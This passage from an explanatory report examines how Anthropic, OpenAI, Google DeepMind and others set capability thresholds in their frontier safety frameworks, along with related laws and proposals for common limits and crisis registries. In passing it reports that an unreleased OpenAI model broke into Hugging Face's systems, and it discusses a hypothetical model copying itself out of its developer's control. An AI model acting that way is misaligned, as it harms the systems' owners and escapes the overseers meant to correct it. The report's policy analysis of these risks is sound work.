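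The scope of a minimum also depends on which companies it includes. By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, have no capability thresholds. The other nine all cover biological weapons in some form, but only six cover automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. A minimum for AI research would either exclude half the companies with frameworks or require them to accept something new.

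One company's weak safeguards can also lead others to weaken theirs. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards better than the competitor's, and not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add less risk. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively. A common minimum could help prevent this, but only if it removed or limited these exceptions.

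### Combining the strictest parts

The companies could instead each adopt the best practices from the others' frameworks. In the same study, published in December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. If every company adopted the best practices of all twelve, the median score would triple to 54 per cent.

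Combining the companies' best practices would bring the smallest improvement in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and is where the workshop most needed it. The combined score there would be only 39 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for governance, such as who decides and who checks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies could learn a good deal from one another about oversight, but none had a good method for setting thresholds that the others could copy.

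These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague document and careful staff would score badly. The researchers also had to use their own judgment in scoring, and they assessed Anthropic's policy before the February rewrite. In October 2025, a CeSIA researcher co-wrote a similar Oxford comparison of company frameworks with risk-management standards.

### Thresholds from outside the companies

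CeSIA recognised that the companies' own thresholds might be too weak to build on. Alongside the merger, it proposed better risk modelling, with thresholds set by independent experts and civil society. The method starts with an acceptable level of harm and works back to the level of ability at which a model would exceed it. CeSIA compared this to civil aviation, where regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one per billion flight hours.

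Suppose experts set a limit for Northgate's model of one extra disastrous cyberattack in 100 years. They estimate that 50 criminal groups a year would try to use it, and that one attempt in 1,000 would end in disaster. That makes one disaster every 20 years, five times the limit. Northgate must either block four fifths of the attempts or hold the model back. The limit doesn't depend on what other companies consider acceptable, so a lax competitor cannot loosen it.

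The estimates behind this calculation are weak. If only one attempt in 10,000 ended in disaster, the same model would cause one disaster every 200 years and could be released without filters. AI experts have very little evidence comparable to the decades of flights and accidents that aviation regulators can learn from. CeSIA itself considers current risk modelling poor. It also accepts that a threshold can be too strict. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, and CeSIA thinks a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

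A simpler option is a threshold that outsiders can measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. METR already measures this for shorter tasks. An independent body would decide when a model had reached the limit. This would avoid the arguments about generations and baselines, but someone would still have to show why the danger begins at two months rather than one or six.

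Thresholds from outside would also lack the main advantage of CeSIA's merger, because the companies would not already support them. CeSIA would have to persuade the companies to adopt them or regulators to require them. The EU Code of Practice could give regulators a basis for doing so. Under Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. "Substantially" faster progress would be hard to defend as a measurable level, so regulators could ask for a number even if the companies never agreed on one.

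## Attempts at common thresholds since the workshop, March to December 2026

As far as is known, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had not agreed on a common threshold by early December 2026. Each still had its own framework. Some thresholds had moved closer together, but no known source connects those changes to the London workshop. New laws require companies to state their thresholds but allow those thresholds to differ.

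### Changes to the companies' frameworks

Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between April and July, and two of them changed the threshold for AI research. In March the threshold was two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace within one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in what models can do or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in what models can do, which is the harder threshold to reach because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double that progress.

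Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, models can reach the threshold in two ways. They can become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress can double in pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

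The first way is close to Google DeepMind's automation threshold. The second has a new baseline, which probably brings Anthropic's threshold closer to OpenAI's by loosening it. Anthropic now requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest it has seen over an extended period without significant help from AI. If that period was 2024, and progress then was one and a half times the 2018–2024 average, Anthropic's threshold has risen from two times that average to three, while OpenAI's remains at seven and a half.

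Anthropic also settled a difficult case in July. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved Northgate's progress, but AI systems doing research bring it back to the usual pace. Northgate has not reached Anthropic's threshold, even though its progress is double what it would have been without AI, because the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

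In autumn 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's threshold is similar but concerns overall capabilities and uses a different baseline, so METR's estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

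Anthropic's higher threshold for new biological and chemical weapons also moved closer to OpenAI's Critical level for threats like anthrax. In March it covered weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and by July it covered consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of the pandemic. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical level, while Anthropic plans to respond at its threshold by extending its existing protections to more uses and advising policymakers on detecting the threat.

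Google DeepMind made a smaller change on 17 April. It added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier, according to that day's update to its post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). These levels sit below its critical levels, somewhat as OpenAI's High level sits below Critical.

OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold in August. It concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No finished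 rewrite is known.

None of Anthropic's four revisions added a cyber threshold, so a model identical to Astra could have reached OpenAI's highest level without reaching any cyber threshold at Anthropic. Even without such a threshold, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and released a successor with safeguards in June.

The companies' responses have become more similar in form. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before each stage of development and deployment. Google DeepMind already reviewed such arguments, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are also based on them. Each company still decides for itself whether its argument is good enough, though Anthropic sometimes also submits its risk reports to outside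 reviewers.

No company credits a joint process with other companies in its revision. Anthropic attributes the July change to issues "that have come up in discussion" and does not identify who took part. Flynn and colleagues credit experts across industry, academia and government, but they are discussing the September 2025 version, which predates the workshop. OpenAI planned to bring in outside organisations to help with its rewrite, according to a blog post by Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company. The post does not name them, and outside advice to one company would not be harmonization.

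### What the laws standardize

CeSIA had hoped to get common definitions into the guidelines for Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice. Under the measure, companies choose their own criteria, normally measurable tiers of model capability, but must justify them and allow a safety margin. For example, Northgate could set its cyber tier at five successful attacks out of twenty and Southgate at ten, and both could comply if they justified their choices.

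Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a panel in which Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, contrasted these powers with those of Britain's institute, which tests models by invitation.

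The Commission can therefore challenge a company whose tiers are vague or poorly justified. If it told Southgate, and then other companies, that ten successes was too many, a common minimum could emerge case by case. That would be close to CeSIA's fallback, in which regulators set the thresholds, but it would depend on how the Commission uses its powers, since the code contains no common minimum.

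American state laws leave the choice of thresholds to companies too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but companies must work out which model abilities create that risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks.

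Such laws were always likely to preserve differences between companies because the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for them, as GovAI observes. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with the legal requirements partly in separate documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company handles statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the EU code, but says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026).

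The EU code may have done more to standardize the list of risks. It names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings for the last two, though manipulation is not among the three areas that the company's Preparedness Framework tracks. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. With a shared list, companies at least publish something comparable on each risk.

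The US government has also intervened against individual models. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the successor to Mythos, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Such orders don't give other companies a threshold to plan around.

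By spring CeSIA wanted binding risk thresholds, model evaluations that did not depend on the companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law, and international coordination so that no company had to "choose between caution and survival". Anthropic has a similar long-term aim. It argues in its policy that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonize their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

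### Would measurable thresholds be enough?

For the July *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. They found that even the fuller frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It also wanted outsiders to be able to enforce OpenAI's thresholds, and wanted OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

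Measurable thresholds would make differences between companies easier to see, but each company could still choose its own number. Even companies that chose the same number might make different decisions, because test scores depend heavily on how long a model may think, as Noam Brown of OpenAI showed at the Seoul Alignment Workshop in July. GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent on a cyber test and its predecessor scored 79 per cent, but the older model had thought for longer, so the scores hid a large difference in ability. The newest models keep improving with more thinking time, so testers can't keep adding time until the score levels off.

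Suppose two developers, Northgate and Southgate, both agree to act if a model succeeds in at least five of twenty attacks. Northgate lets its model think for a day and counts nine successes. Southgate gives an identical model ten minutes per attack, counts three successes and releases it. To make their decisions consistent, they would also have to agree on thinking time, the tools available to the model and the network it attacks.

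At the same event, Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute called for more agreement on what should trigger a mandatory safety evaluation. Many rules use the amount of computation that went into a model, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of risk. Kim would combine it with demonstrated capability, autonomy, the tools a model can reach, how widely people use it, and how sensitive the setting is. This would measure risk better, but regulators would have to agree on how much weight to give each factor. Lisa Soder of the European AI Office, speaking personally, said that identical rules everywhere would leave less room to find out which rules work.

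### The companies propose common limits

By summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute notes that both attached heavy conditions. Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on the same verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

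In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. On 29 September six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Press accounts of the essay and the accord mention no shared capability threshold. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own framework, but two companies with different frameworks could both pass.

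OpenAI came closer to a common threshold on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. The company developed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company argues that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals, as CeSIA argued to donors a year earlier.

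OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The measure is attractive because developers can track gradual changes from one model to the next, without waiting for a model to pass or fail a particular dangerous task.

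Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a common limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in capability when given time to reason. OpenAI published its models' past scores to encourage a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them. Press reports give no value for the first threshold, and OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce it.

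Amodei published a second essay the same day, proposing to settle the enforcement question by law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Reports of his plan give no values for these thresholds either.

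As a common response, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which may indicate how long it thinks it can wait while competitors have no such rule. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, whose company had retreated from one of its voluntary commitments in February, welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company's retreat from such commitments is enough to endanger the public.

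A law passed by Congress would remove that weakness within the United States. President Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China could catch up. Amodei would address that concern by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that American companies keep enough of a lead to be careful. His plan would create common thresholds for American companies while treating Chinese developers mainly as rivals to hold back. CeSIA and its partners had tried to bring Western and Chinese developers into the same discussion in Singapore.

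### What happens after a threshold fails

Common thresholds would help companies act before a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the frameworks neglect what companies and governments should do together once prevention has failed. Each company bears the costs of its own preparation, while the benefits spread to everyone, so companies prepare too little. In a crisis, they may have to hold the most important conversations for the first time, without knowing how the others will decide.

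One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Suppose this happened at Northgate, which had adopted the same cyber threshold as Southgate. Southgate would know from the shared threshold when to strengthen its own safeguards, but not whether to stop running a similar model, what to ask cloud providers to look for, or whether Northgate expected help. Mengesha therefore wants companies to disclose their triggers and the reasoning they would use to decide how to respond to a warning.

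Common thresholds could still make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players are unsure where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it and understand the stakes, because each expects the others to contribute less. If an AI company knew that its competitors would all act at the same point, it would have less reason to fear being the only one to stop. Companies would still not know where the danger begins, and an agreed threshold set too high could give them false confidence.

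Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond that they would lose if they did not follow their plans. The companies would not need to agree on a threshold first, so the registry could start while the disputes over fivefold and twofold speed-ups continued. But Mengesha expects companies to resist any precise trigger, because vague ones leave them more freedom when competitors press ahead.
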